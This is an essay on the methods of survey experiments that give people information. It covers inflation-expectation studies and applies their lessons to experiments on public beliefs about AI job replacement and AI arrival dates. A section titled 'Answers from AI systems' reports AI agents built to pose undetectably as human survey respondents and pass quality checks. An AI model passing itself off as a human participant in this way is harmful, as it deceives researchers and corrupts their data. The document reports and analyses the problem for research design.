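The average learning rate is then the share of people who don't yet know the figure multiplied by the weight those people give it. Suppose that nobody in the American survey knew the inflation rate in 2018 and that people who didn't know it always had a learning rate of 0.75. A fall in the average to 0.25 by late 2021 would mean that two-thirds of participants knew the figure by then. They would have looked stubborn in the data because they had learned the figure before the survey began.

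The model treats this earlier learning as a choice. People can look up an official statistic, or they can work out inflation for themselves from the prices they see. They look it up if:

φ ≤ (ω / 2) × ln(1 + inflation variance / noise variance)

Here φ is the effort of finding the statistic, ω is the mental effort of processing a unit of information, and the noise variance measures how imprecise the statistic is as a guide to inflation. More volatile inflation raises the right-hand side, and heavier news coverage lowers φ. Either change makes more people look up the figure. They then work out less for themselves, so they end up about as unsure as before, which matches the surveys. We can't tell from the data whether people sought out the news or just came across it.

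A direct comparison of attentive and inattentive people gives a similar result. In a euro area survey from late 2022, people who said they paid much or a great deal of attention to inflation had a learning rate of about zero, compared with 0.19 for the rest. The evidence for a difference is moderate (p = 0.06), and the researchers did not assign attention at random. But the two groups were equally uncertain about future inflation, so greater confidence among the attentive group is unlikely to explain the difference.

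Confidence and prior knowledge are thus separate reasons for a small response. An experimenter can tell them apart by asking participants how sure they are and whether they have already seen the figure. The results also show that learning rates can change over time. A rate measured in 2018 would have badly overstated how much Americans would learn from the same message in 2021, and a rate from an early experiment on AI may likewise overstate learning if the public has since read more about the subject.

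### Statements, newspapers and supermarket prices

In the 2018 experiment, Coibion and colleagues compared several ways of delivering much the same news. One group read the full statement that the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee issued after its latest meeting, and another read a *USA Today* article about the meeting. The statement is long and technical, yet it lowered inflation expectations by about 1.2 percentage points, as much as the committee's inflation forecast did on its own. The article, written for ordinary readers, had about half that effect.

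The researchers think that readers discounted the article because it came from a newspaper. In their survey, people rated newspapers as less credible than social media or friends and family. People with less education and lower incomes discounted the article most, but responded to the official statement much as everyone else did. The statement was harder to read, so reading difficulty probably doesn't explain why they discounted the article.

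However, the article and the statement also differed in content, so the role of the source is uncertain. A second newspaper article produced a similar response, which makes a quirk of one article a less likely explanation, but both articles may have left out something that mattered in the statement. A cleaner test would give everyone the same text and vary only the publisher's name. Putting a newspaper's name on the official statement would deceive participants, but the researchers might avoid this by using a news agency story that several papers had printed.

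The effect of a message depends on its subject as well as its source. In *Forward Guidance and Household Expectations*, Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues tested 22 messages about inflation and interest rates on more than 25,000 Americans. Information about interest rates in the current and following year strongly affected households' expectations. A message can therefore change people's beliefs about the economy without giving them a figure for what they are forecasting.

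Cavallo and the other researchers found that people still gave considerable weight to their memories of supermarket prices when they had inflation statistics in front of them, and that those memories were inaccurate. This seems to conflict with the 2011 survey, in which the official figure for food prices had no effect on inflation expectations. The two results are compatible if people trust their own memories of prices more than an average that someone else has calculated.

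Differences between groups seem to matter less. Participants in the 2018 experiment who started from the same prior responded in broadly similar ways to most messages, whatever their background. But Armantier and colleagues found that men and women updated differently, even after accounting for their errors and uncertainty. The 2018 sample was about 60 times larger, so its result deserves more weight, but the two studies used different messages and questions.

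### Spending and hiring

The 2018 experiment only partly supports the theory that people who expect higher inflation buy sooner. Using both scanner records and participants' own reports, Coibion and colleagues found that participants spent more per month over the next six months if the information had raised their inflation expectations. The effect was strongest among people with higher incomes and more education. But participants whose expectations rose also bought fewer cars, houses and other expensive items, where buying early could save the most money.

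A smaller experiment in the Netherlands produced a similar result for large purchases. In *How Does Consumption Respond to News About Inflation?*, Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues found that higher expected inflation sharply reduced spending on durable goods. Their estimate for other spending was too imprecise to show whether it rose or fell. The Dutch study had a tenth as many households, followed their spending for three months instead of six, and used two messages instead of seven, so it could easily have missed an increase like the American one.

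In all the studies, higher expected inflation reduced large purchases, but only in the American one did it increase everyday spending. People may put off large purchases because they take higher inflation as a sign of hard times ahead. If so, the estimates combine the effects of beliefs about prices and beliefs about the household's own prospects. This is hard to rule out in the American experiment because some of its messages covered unemployment, gasoline prices or the overall economy.

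Evidence on firms comes from a long-running Bank of Italy survey of about 1,150 firms each quarter. Since 2012, the bank has told a randomly chosen group of them the latest inflation rates for Italy and the euro area before asking what inflation they expect. The other firms answer without being given these rates. Firms stay in the same group until the next random reshuffle, which can be years away, so the informed firms get new information every quarter. This repetition is useful because the effect of a single message may fade before a manager makes any decision.

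Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Tiziano Ropele used this survey in a 2020 study. They reported that the information had large effects on firms' inflation expectations, and that changes in those expectations affected investment and employment. An experiment on firms in New Zealand also found effects on investment and employment. These are better tests than asking managers what they would do hypothetically, but Vilfort and Zhang's reanalysis of the growth-forecast experiment showed that such estimates can be fragile.

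The Italian survey also shows that such experiments can reveal less about behavior when firms already pay attention to inflation. While inflation was low, firms that were told the latest rate had different expectations from firms that weren't, so researchers could check whether their hiring differed too. Once the learning rate had fallen to 0.04, the two groups expected nearly the same inflation. Expectations may have mattered more to firms in those years than before, but the experiment had almost no power to detect this.

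## When a changed answer is not a changed belief

The learning rates in most of the inflation experiments come from answers that people gave minutes after reading a figure. People can change their answer without learning anything, or learn something without changing it. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the groups still read different things, and the reading itself can change people's answers without changing their beliefs.

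### Pleasing the researcher

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and adjust their answers to help. Someone who has just read that experts fear an AI catastrophe can easily guess that the researcher expects a higher risk estimate, while the control group gets no such hint.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately induced the problem to measure it. They gave about 19,000 online participants standard economics tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. The researchers told some participants that they expected them to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. If an ordinary study sends a weaker hint than these statements, the average answer without any hint lies between the averages of the two groups. Across 11 tasks, the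 gap between the groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. It averaged 0.6 when the researchers instead told participants that doing more, or less, than normal would be a favor to them.

The same method gives limits on the effect of a piece of information:

lowest effect = treated group told "less" − control group told "more"

highest effect = treated group told "more" − control group told "less"

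Suppose the treated groups report average catastrophe probabilities of 10% when told "less" and 12% when told "more", and the control groups report 6% and 7%. The effect is then between 3 and 6 percentage points, so demand alone can't explain it.

Whether 0.13 standard deviations is small depends on the outcome being measured. Haaland and colleagues recommend making studies large enough to detect an effect of 0.15, which is only slightly larger. Information usually changes beliefs much more than it changes policy preferences, so experimenter demand could more easily explain a slight rise in support for regulating AI than a large change in a forecast.

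Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, looked for demand effects in political surveys with over 12,000 participants. They repeated five published designs, one of which tested whether an article stressing free speech made people more willing to allow a white supremacist rally. Telling randomly chosen participants the hypothesis did not make the results fit it better. Adding a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis increased one effect by 14 percentage points among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. These workers could evidently produce the desired result, but did so only when paid. The bonus made no detectable difference in samples from a survey company.

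Many participants couldn't pick the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it. Gaurav Sood's explanation, discussed in *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), is that people show no demand effects because they aren't reading carefully. If he is right, the inattention that prevents demand effects also keeps people from learning from the text. If half of a treated group skips a forecast and the other half raises its answers by 10 points, the measured average effect will be 5 points.

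*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 estimates from 52 studies that gave participants hints about the hypothesis. The hints moved answers toward the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but the predicted range for a new study runs from −0.46 to 0.89, with negative values meaning answers moved away from it. By contrast, *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports that learning the hypothesis changed what participants thought the study was about but not how they answered. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects.

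The average risk of demand effects seems low in online surveys. But neither of the two large studies asked about AI, and Haaland and colleagues suspect that demand matters more on sensitive topics where participants care about pleasing the researcher. A survey that names a campaign group as its sponsor gives a much stronger hint about the desired answer than an anonymous one. Experimenters studying AI risk would do better to add groups that receive hints than to rely on an average from other topics.

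### Anchors and moods

People's estimates drift toward numbers they have just seen, even irrelevant ones. When the number is an expert forecast, this effect, called anchoring, looks the same as learning. Someone with no settled view on the chance of an AI catastrophe may answer 6% after reading "5%" simply because 5 was the last number they saw.

The most direct test is to add an irrelevant-number arm, a group that sees a similar number about something else. Suppose people who read an expert forecast of 5% close 30% of the gap between their prior and 5%, while people who read an unrelated statistic of 5% close 8% of it. The forecast itself then accounts for about 22 percentage points of the apparent 30% learning rate.

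The 2011 inflation survey by Armantier and colleagues accidentally came close to testing for anchoring. If seeing any small percentage lowered people's answers, the survey's food price figure should have lowered them, but it had no detectable effect. The sample was small, though, and anchoring could be stronger for AI catastrophe, since people probably have firmer ideas about inflation.

Researchers can also ask people to state the belief in words, or on a different scale from the signal, so that they have no number to copy. The answer format itself affects answers, so this question is best asked in addition to the original one.

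Priming changes what people have in mind, or their mood, without changing what they believe about the facts. A page about human extinction may frighten people into giving higher answers for a few minutes, regardless of the evidence it contains. Asking everyone for their priors helps, because it makes the control group think about the subject too, but using an active control group helps more.

When the treatment is an argument or a story, there may be no second forecast to give, so researchers can instead use a placebo text of similar length and style. In one experiment on AI catastrophe, the control group read an argument about music production. A neutral text like this controls for the effort of reading but not for fear. Separating fear from learning would require a second placebo about something equally grim, such as a pandemic.

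When people whose priors were further from the signal change their answers more, economists often treat this as a sign of real learning. The pattern is reasonable evidence against priming, which gives people no particular number to move toward, but poor evidence against anchoring, because an anchor also shifts answers most among people who start far from it.

### Answering the same question twice

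Some movement comes from errors in the first answer, such as the typing mistakes that make control groups drift toward a signal they never saw. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, because unusually high or low answers tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. In a simple model:

expected second answer = group average + r × (first answer − group average)

Here r is the share of the variation in first answers that reflects real differences in belief. If the group average is 10% and r is 0.7, people who first say 50% will say 38% on average when asked again. If they read an expert forecast of 5% in between and it doesn't change their beliefs, a study without a control group would still find that they moved 12 of the 45 points toward the forecast, a learning rate of 0.27.

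A randomized control group removes this error. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (Balla-Elliott, 2025) points to a partial check for studies that lack one. If beliefs are what drive policy preferences, people whose beliefs did not change should not change their preferences either. If their preferences do change, being asked again may be the cause.

Consistency pressure works in the other direction and hides learning. Someone who has just said 20% may not want to say 10% two minutes later, even after reading a convincing forecast. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) describes six political experiments on 13,163 US adults, which randomly varied whether each person gave their opinion once or twice. Asking twice made the effects 20% smaller on average (95% confidence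 interval 11.5% to 28.5%). Putting more questions between the two measurements did not help.

In the experiment most like an information-provision study, researchers told people that foreign aid is about 1% of the federal budget. The effect of this information shrank by 12%, 26% and 39% in three samples, although only the 39% reduction was clearly more than chance.

Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most cases, because knowing where each person started roughly halves the standard error. Suppose asking once gives a standard error of 5 points, and asking twice cuts it to 2.5 but introduces a bias of 2 points. The typical total error from asking twice is then √(2² + 2.5²) = 3.2 points instead of 5. In a very large study, asking once is more accurate. If it gives a standard error of 1 point, asking twice with the same bias gives a typical error of about 2.1 points, nearly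 all of it bias.

It is also uncertain how far the 20% applies to numerical beliefs. Haaland and colleagues report that in Roth and Wohlfart's recession experiment, asking participants for their priors did not significantly change the learning rate. A researcher with the resources could ask only a random half of participants for their priors and compare the two halves.

Asking participants whether they changed their minds can't replace asking them the same question twice, because their reports often don't match the change in their answers. In three of the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, about 30% of people gave a different answer the second time. Of these, half said their view had stayed the same, and another 11% reported a change in the opposite direction from the change in their answers.

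### Remedies when nobody knows the answer

An obfuscated follow-up is a later survey of the same people that looks like an unrelated study. Haaland and Roth had a market research company send generic invitations that mentioned only the pay and the length, and the survey had a new consent form and opened with questions about demographics and unrelated issues. Participants who don't connect the two surveys have no reason to please the first researcher or to match their earlier answers. The influence of anchors and moods from the first survey should also have faded, but participants may have forgotten some of what they learned too. An effect that persists is therefore good evidence that beliefs changed, but an effect could disappear either because beliefs never changed or because participants forgot the information.

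Researchers can also check answers against real behavior. Some have let participants sign anonymous petitions or direct money to political organizations, assuming that people are less willing to please a stranger when they have to give something up. A study of AI risk could let participants choose between donating to a group that wants to slow AI development and one that wants to speed it up, which would also hide what the researcher hopes to find. But beliefs can change without behavior following. In one experiment that Haaland and colleagues describe, information made people 12 percentage points more likely to believe that income inequality had risen but barely changed their policy preferences.

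Neither remedy requires anyone to know the true probability of an AI catastrophe, and the same goes for irrelevant numbers and placebo texts. Payment for accuracy does require a known answer. It reduces the gap between Democrats and Republicans on questions such as the unemployment rate, which suggests that some partisans otherwise give answers they don't quite believe. For a future event, the standard method is a scoring rule such as:

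payment = 1 − (outcome − answer)²

Participants are paid 1 − (outcome − answer)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% maximizes their expected payment by answering 20%. This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody can collect the payment if it happens. Participants should then care only about the payment if it doesn't happen, 1 − answer², which is highest when they answer zero, whatever they believe.

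Researchers can instead pay people for accurately predicting what experts will say, but this measures beliefs about experts. They can also pay for accurate forecasts of next year's AI test scores, which can be checked but don't answer the question about catastrophe. Even when a question already has an answer, payment can backfire. Haaland and colleagues cite evidence that it has much the same effect as suggesting that people search the web.

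Another technique fails for the same reason, because the researcher has to know the truth to use it. Researchers sometimes tell participants that a statement has, say, a two-thirds chance of being true and otherwise states the opposite of the truth. This lets researchers give participants different signals without deceiving them and calculate exactly how much a Bayesian should update.

### Answers from AI systems

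Some answers may not come from people. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood published an account of an AI system he had built to complete surveys on its own. According to the abstract in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human. *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025), by Verasight, a survey company with an interest in the matter, describes such systems as virtually undetectable and notes that their answers to substantive questions differ from people's.

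Westwood showed that an AI system can pass as a survey participant, but not how many participants are AI systems. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and two follow-up papers overstate the threat and treat several distinct risks as one. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of the critics works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it. None of this settles the argument, which requires counts of AI participants in live surveys.

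Ordinary quality checks can't supply those counts. In mid-2024, Jordan and colleagues excluded about 12% of respondents from the online panel Lucid for failing at least two of six checks, compared with about 1% on Prolific. Such checks catch careless people and crude programs, but a capable AI system passes them. In 2021, Haaland and colleagues recommended open-ended questions because programs tended to give identical or nonsensical replies. That advice is much less useful now, and real people's replies are no longer a reliable basis for comparison, since some participants use language models to write them. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) examines this practice.

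Random assignment spreads AI respondents evenly across groups, but they can still distort the result. Suppose people have a learning rate of 0.3 and 10% of the sample is AI systems. The measured rate would be 0.27 if the systems ignore the forecast and 0.37 if they adopt it completely. AI systems may also be unusually prone to demand effects, because a system that reads every word lacks the inattention that seems to protect surveys of people.

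Panels that recruit by random selection are harder to infiltrate because nobody can sign up a thousand fake members. They offer less protection against a real member who has an AI assistant answer the survey.

### No effect, or too few participants

A result that is "not statistically significant" is compatible with zero effect, but it may also be compatible with a large one. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a chosen margin in either direction. The researcher sets the margin before seeing the data, as the smallest effect that would matter. At the usual 5% level, the data rule out such effects if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the negative and positive values of the margin.

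The table uses invented results and a margin of 0.15 standard deviations.

| Participants per group | Estimated effect | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | −0.21 to 0.25 | Study too small to tell |
| 700 | 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.11 | No effect large enough to matter |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 | A real effect, but too small to matter |

The choice of margin matters as much as the data. A researcher who chooses it after seeing the results can make almost any weak result pass by setting a wide enough margin. If a message is free to send to millions of people, even an effect of 0.05 standard deviations might be worthwhile, and the second study in the table could not rule out an effect of that size.

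Mummolo and Peterson's work on demand effects includes an inconclusive null result. They checked whether people who had guessed the purpose of one experiment showed larger effects in the next. The estimated difference was 6 percentage points with a standard error of 4, so the 90% interval runs from about −1 to 13. This result would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. They therefore calculated how large the bias would be if the 6 points were real and due entirely to demand. People who had guessed the purpose made up about 38% of the sample, so the average effect would be 2 to 3 points too high. When Mummolo and Peterson subtracted 3 points from each of 40 estimates in an earlier set of survey experiments, only two lost statistical significance.

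## Experiments that give people a forecast about AI and jobs

The design used in the inflation experiments suits job losses because the forecast and the belief are both percentages. Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) adapted Roth and Wohlfart's recession experiment to generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images, in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published the study.

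The researchers surveyed full-time workers aged 20 to 59 in May and June 2024 and analyzed answers from 1,726 people in Japan and 2,399 in the United States. They recruited only people in office, engineering, professional and creative jobs, partly because they expected generative AI to affect these jobs most, so the results don't describe either country's whole workforce.

Participants first said what percentage of current jobs they thought generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years. One group then read that a "well-known study on AI" estimated that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs in the future. Another group read the same sentence with 47% instead. The sentence gave no source or date. Participants then forecast job replacement again and answered questions about the economy, their own jobs and whether they wanted to use generative AI at work. A third group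 read about astronomy, but the published analysis excludes that group.

### Where the 14% and 47% came from

Only one of the two figures concerned generative AI, and neither was an estimate of jobs replaced. The 14% is the share of US employment "exposed to automation by AI" in the lowest scenario of a 2023 Goldman Sachs report by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani. The 47% comes from a 2017 article by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne on how susceptible jobs are to computerization, published five years before ChatGPT.

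Aoki and colleagues wrote "replaced" because they thought participants would understand "exposed" in different ways. They acknowledge that the word might make AI sound more threatening, and that people who knew the original research might notice the change.

The experiment can still show how much a number changes people's answers, but not whether the answers become more accurate. A participant who recognized the 47% figure had good reason to ignore it. The 47% message was not the truthful signal that an active control is supposed to give each group.

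### Small changes in belief

Before reading anything, the median participant in both countries expected generative AI to replace 10% of jobs within a year and 20% within five. The median ten-year forecast was 30% in Japan and 33% in the United States, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site whose Japanese affiliate paid for the survey. Many people therefore started between the two signals of 14% and 47%. Under the updating formula, the 14% should lower their ten-year forecasts and the 47% should raise them.

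For a Japanese worker with a ten-year prior of 30% and the estimated learning rate of 0.11, the formula gives:

after reading 14%: 30 + 0.11 × (14 − 30) = 28.2%

after reading 47%: 30 + 0.11 × (47 − 30) = 31.9%

The two messages were 33 points apart, so this worker's forecast should differ by 3.6 points depending on which one they received. At one year, where the learning rate was only 0.03, a worker who started at 10% would end at 10.1% or 11.1%. The table compares these predicted gaps with the actual gaps between the groups' average answers.

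| Workers | Forecast horizon | Learning rate | Predicted gap, in points | Observed gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 year | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Japan | 5 years | 0.07 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Japan | 10 years | 0.11 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| United States | 1 year | 0.02 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| United States | 5 years | 0.05 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| United States | 10 years | 0.07 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The match is rough because the learning rates come from regressions that adjust for priors and personal characteristics, while the observed gaps are raw. The learning rates are far below the 0.75 found for American households told about inflation in 2018, and also below the 0.25 found in late 2021.

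Much of the reason is that many people didn't change their answers. About 70% of the Japanese workers and 55% of the Americans gave the same one-year forecast twice. For the ten-year forecast, the shares were 59% and 46%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because if the Japanese workers who kept their ten-year forecasts had a learning rate of zero, the rest still averaged only about 0.27.

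The forecast's lack of a date probably matters too. A person can fully accept that AI will eventually replace 47% of jobs and still expect it to replace 10% within a year, so a one-year learning rate of zero doesn't mean that person rejected the forecast. Learning rates are higher for longer horizons, as we would expect if people took the message as a long-term forecast.

Aoki and colleagues offer another explanation, that people are less sure about the distant future and so rely more on experts. Their data give this limited support, because the share of participants who said they were confident was nearly the same for one-year and ten-year forecasts (82% and 78% in the United States, 35% and 32% in Japan).

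Confidence does seem to matter when people are compared with each other. Americans who were not confident in their ten-year forecasts had a learning rate of 0.15, against 0.05 for those who were. The rate was also 0.15 for Americans who didn't use generative AI privately, against about 0.03 for those who did. As in the inflation surveys, people who already know a subject may have less to learn from a headline figure, though confidence and AI use were not randomly assigned.

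The study also shows how badly a simpler design could have gone wrong. The regression was:

revision = b0 + b1 × (signal − prior) + b2 × prior + personal characteristics

With the prior held constant, people's gaps differ only because they read different numbers, so b1 is the learning rate. For one-year forecasts in Japan, b1 was 0.03 and b2 was −0.23. People with high priors lowered their forecasts a good deal whichever number they had read, as regression to the mean would produce. If everyone had read the same number, the apparent learning rate would have been 0.03 + 0.23 = 0.26.

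Some of that extra movement could be real, if reading about any study makes people with extreme views moderate them. Oddly, among Japanese workers who read the 47% figure, more lowered their ten-year forecast (23%) than raised it (19%). The paper omits the astronomy group, which would show how much answers change when people are simply asked again.

### One gap divided by three beliefs

In Japan, workers who read the higher figure were more interested in using generative AI at work. Among those who didn't already do so, Aoki and colleagues estimate that raising someone's one-year forecast of job replacement by one point makes them 4.9 percentage points more likely to want to use it. The effect is 2.2 percentage points for the five-year forecast and 1.4 for the ten-year forecast. They found no clear effect on interest in using generative AI in the United States, or on interest in learning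 about it in either country.

Taken literally, the one-year estimate is implausible. It implies that raising these Japanese workers' forecasts by four points would increase the share who wanted to use generative AI from about 82% to about 100%.

The three estimates look like separate findings about near and distant job losses, but they are not. Multiplying each one by the predicted gap in belief at its horizon gives:

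1 year: 4.9 × 1.0 ≈ 5

5 years: 2.2 × 2.3 ≈ 5

10 years: 1.4 × 3.6 ≈ 5

The only result is a difference of about 5 percentage points in intended AI use between the two groups. The effect per point of forecast change looks largest at one year because the message changed one-year forecasts least. The data can't show which of the three beliefs, if any, caused this difference. Reading that AI could replace nearly half of all jobs might also persuade people that it is powerful, or make them anxious to keep up with colleagues. The instrumental-variable method allows for anxiety that affects intended use by changing the measured belief, but not for anxiety that affects it directly.

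The one-year estimates also have a weak first stage. A common rule of thumb is that the F-statistic should be at least 10. With a single instrument, the F-statistic is the first-stage estimate divided by its standard error, squared. The published one-year figures give about 11 in Japan and 5 in the United States. The paper reports 7.7 and 5.5, but those figures appear to test all the variables in the regression jointly, including age and occupation. At five and ten years the F-statistic is well above 10, so statistical weakness is mainly a problem at one year, while the problem of other beliefs affects every horizon.

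Small changes in belief also make the estimates sensitive to differences in credibility. Vilfort and Zhang show that an active-control design can tolerate one message being less credible than the other, provided the difference in credibility shifts beliefs less than the difference between the numbers does. In Japan, the numbers shifted one-year forecasts by about one point, so a difference in credibility that shifted them by slightly more than that would break the condition.

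In Japan, each extra point of expected job replacement within a year raised expected inflation by 0.26 points. The researchers suggest this was because people expected a boom in AI investment, though the average effect on expected investment was not statistically significant. In the United States, higher expected job replacement lowered workers' expectations of demand for their own jobs over the next year, especially among graduates. The paper presents the average effect across all workers as marginally significant, but the regression coefficient behind it is not significant.

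The main tables contain 54 average effects across the two countries, and eight are significant at the 10% level. About five would be expected by chance if there were no real effects. Three of the eight are the same five-point gap in intended use, and three more are the Japanese inflation result at different horizons. Both results deserve another test, ideally one that reports the unscaled differences between groups first.

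### Employers who changed their beliefs but not their hiring

A forecast about automation can move beliefs much further. The German tax advisers studied by Brüll and colleagues raised their estimates by an average of 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the occupation, after seeing official figures for all four occupations. Unlike the message about 14% or 47% of jobs, these figures came with a named source and answered exactly the question the advisers had just been asked. An animated chart also showed each adviser's estimates next to the institute's.

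That presentation probably made the figures harder to overlook, but it also made the expected answer obvious. Changes in the advisers' plans are therefore more informative than changes in their estimates. The higher estimates had no detectable effect on plans to hire or dismiss staff. Advisers expected more revenue and profit, with little of the gain going to wages. They also became more likely to plan to train staff and use AI.

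Brüll and colleagues also matched the participants to job advertisements and found no change in the vacancies the participants posted. A desire to please the researchers can't easily explain this result, since the advertisements were not survey answers.

The advisers seem to have read the figures as news about productivity. A fee schedule largely fixes German tax advisers' prices, so they would have to serve more clients to earn more per hour, and suitable staff had been scarce for years. A firm in that position can want to keep a clerk even if it believes that software could do all of the clerk's core tasks, though the same belief might lead other employers to dismiss staff.

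### Telling people when AI will arrive

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024 and randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three texts. Each text said experts predicted that "transformative AI" would be able to replace workers from software engineers to nurses, and gave 2026, 2030 or 2060 as the year it would arrive.

According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about job loss or increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that received forecasts and compared them with the control group, the forecasts increased concern about unemployment caused by technology but had no effect on policy preferences.

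UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the forecast for 2060, the most distant date, significantly raised worry about job loss. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* adds that this worry was about losing a job within the next decade. The result is surprising because a forecast for 2060 seems a poor reason to worry about the next decade.

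Menon and Zhang suggest that people found a forecast for 2060 more believable than one for 2026. A reader who would dismiss a forecast of imminent upheaval might be convinced by a more measured one that large job losses will happen at some point. This is plausible, but the study did not test how credible people found the forecasts. The explanation is also incomplete, because becoming convinced that AI will transform work in 36 years shouldn't make anyone much more worried about the next ten.

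Many Americans may also have already expected AI to arrive soon. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports surveys by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, in which the median American in 2023 expected AI with "general intelligence" in two years and human-level AI in five. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) gives the same two-year median. A person who expected human-level AI in 2028 would have learned little from a forecast of 2026 or 2030.

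Under the updating formula, this explanation could account for the results of the 2026 and 2030 forecasts, but not the 2060 one. With a prior of 2028 and a learning rate of 0.2, a forecast of 2026 would move the expected date to mid-2027, and one of 2030 would move it to mid-2028, changes that would be hard to detect. A forecast of 2060 would move the date to 2034, which should make people less worried about the near future, but the experiment found that they became more worried.

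People may also think about AI's arrival and job losses separately. The workers Aoki and colleagues surveyed two months later expected generative AI to replace only about a tenth of jobs within a year. Someone can expect human-level AI soon and still think most employers will be slow to use it.

Averages could also hide changes in opposite directions, as in the inflation example with priors of 0% and 4%. A forecast of 2030 might lead someone who expected 2050 to choose an earlier date and someone who expected 2025 to choose a later one.

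There may be no difference between the 2060 and 2026 effects to explain. Finding a significant effect for 2060 and none for 2026 does not establish that the two differ. With four groups of about 610 people, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 0.11 standard deviations. An effect of 0.12 would therefore be significant and one of 0.08 would not, even though the difference between them could easily be chance. All three texts may have slightly raised worry by making people think about losing their jobs, which would fit the combined result. Comparing the 2060 and 2026 groups directly, with a confidence interval, would give better evidence than comparing each with the control group.

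### Why policy preferences stayed the same

Menon and Zhang conclude that making a threat feel closer does not necessarily win support for policies against it. Their result fits this, but they would also have found it if worry did affect policy preferences and the texts had not raised worry enough.

For example, suppose the forecasts raised worry by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of worry raises support for retraining by 0.2 standard deviations. Support would then rise by 0.02 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 39,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. The null result is good evidence that reading a short forecast has little effect on policy preferences, but weak evidence about how a large change in belief would affect them.

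Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect the labor market. The findings reduced concern, but they shifted demand for policy in opposite directions depending on what people had believed beforehand.

Information about automation did affect policy views in an experiment by Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh, which Brüll and colleagues cite. It increased workers' support for redistribution but had limited effects on their plans to retrain. Golin and Rauh studied the threat of automation to workers, while Menon and Zhang varied the arrival date of a future technology. People may care more about a risk to their own job than about a date for the whole economy, but comparing two separate studies can't establish this.

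### Trials without results

Newer experiments could help explain these mixed findings, but few have reported results. Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, in June 2026, with 1,500 planned participants and less than two weeks of fieldwork. Their registry entry contains no results.

Their trial gives people an economic explanation instead of a numerical forecast. One video explains how technology can substitute for workers, another explains how it can make workers more productive, and a control video covers an unrelated economic theorem. Participants then answer questions about jobs, incomes, redistribution and AI regulation, and can opt in to training.

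Half of the participants, chosen at random, see the phrase "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before the questions. This tests for priming, because the phrase contains no information about AI's effects. Menon and Zhang's control group would have needed a similar prompt to separate the effect of the forecasts from the effect of being reminded about AI.

The sample may be too small for the policy questions. With about 500 people per video, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations between two videos. Effects on policy preferences are often smaller than that.

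*The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a survey experiment listed for a conference in April 2026, comes closer to the inflation design. It corrects people's beliefs about the automation risk of their own jobs and measures their economic anxiety and support for public policies. The conference summary gives no findings. Researchers running a Japanese panel experiment will question participants again in 2027. Other researchers, instead of giving workers a forecast, have shown them videos of AI doing their own tasks.

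## Experiments with news stories and political messages about AI

People usually come across forecasts about AI in articles or speeches, mixed with examples, tone and emotion. Experiments with such texts can compare groups but can't estimate a learning rate, because a text is not a number on the scale used to measure the belief.

In a May 2024 experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. A control group read only a one-sentence definition. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, the effect AI would have on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. The benefits article raised the average rating by 0.40 points and the risks article lowered it by 0.80.

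A reader's learning rate depends on how far the evidence should have moved them. Suppose a reader of the risks article moves from 4 to 3.2. If the evidence justified a rating of 3, the learning rate is 0.8, and if it justified a rating of 1, the learning rate is 0.27. Nobody can say which is right, so the results don't establish that people learn twice as much from bad news. The risks article may also have had stronger evidence or more frightening examples.

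The experiment measures the total effect of reading one of these articles, which an editor or a government agency would want to know before publishing something similar. The risks article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the benefits article had no detectable effect on it.

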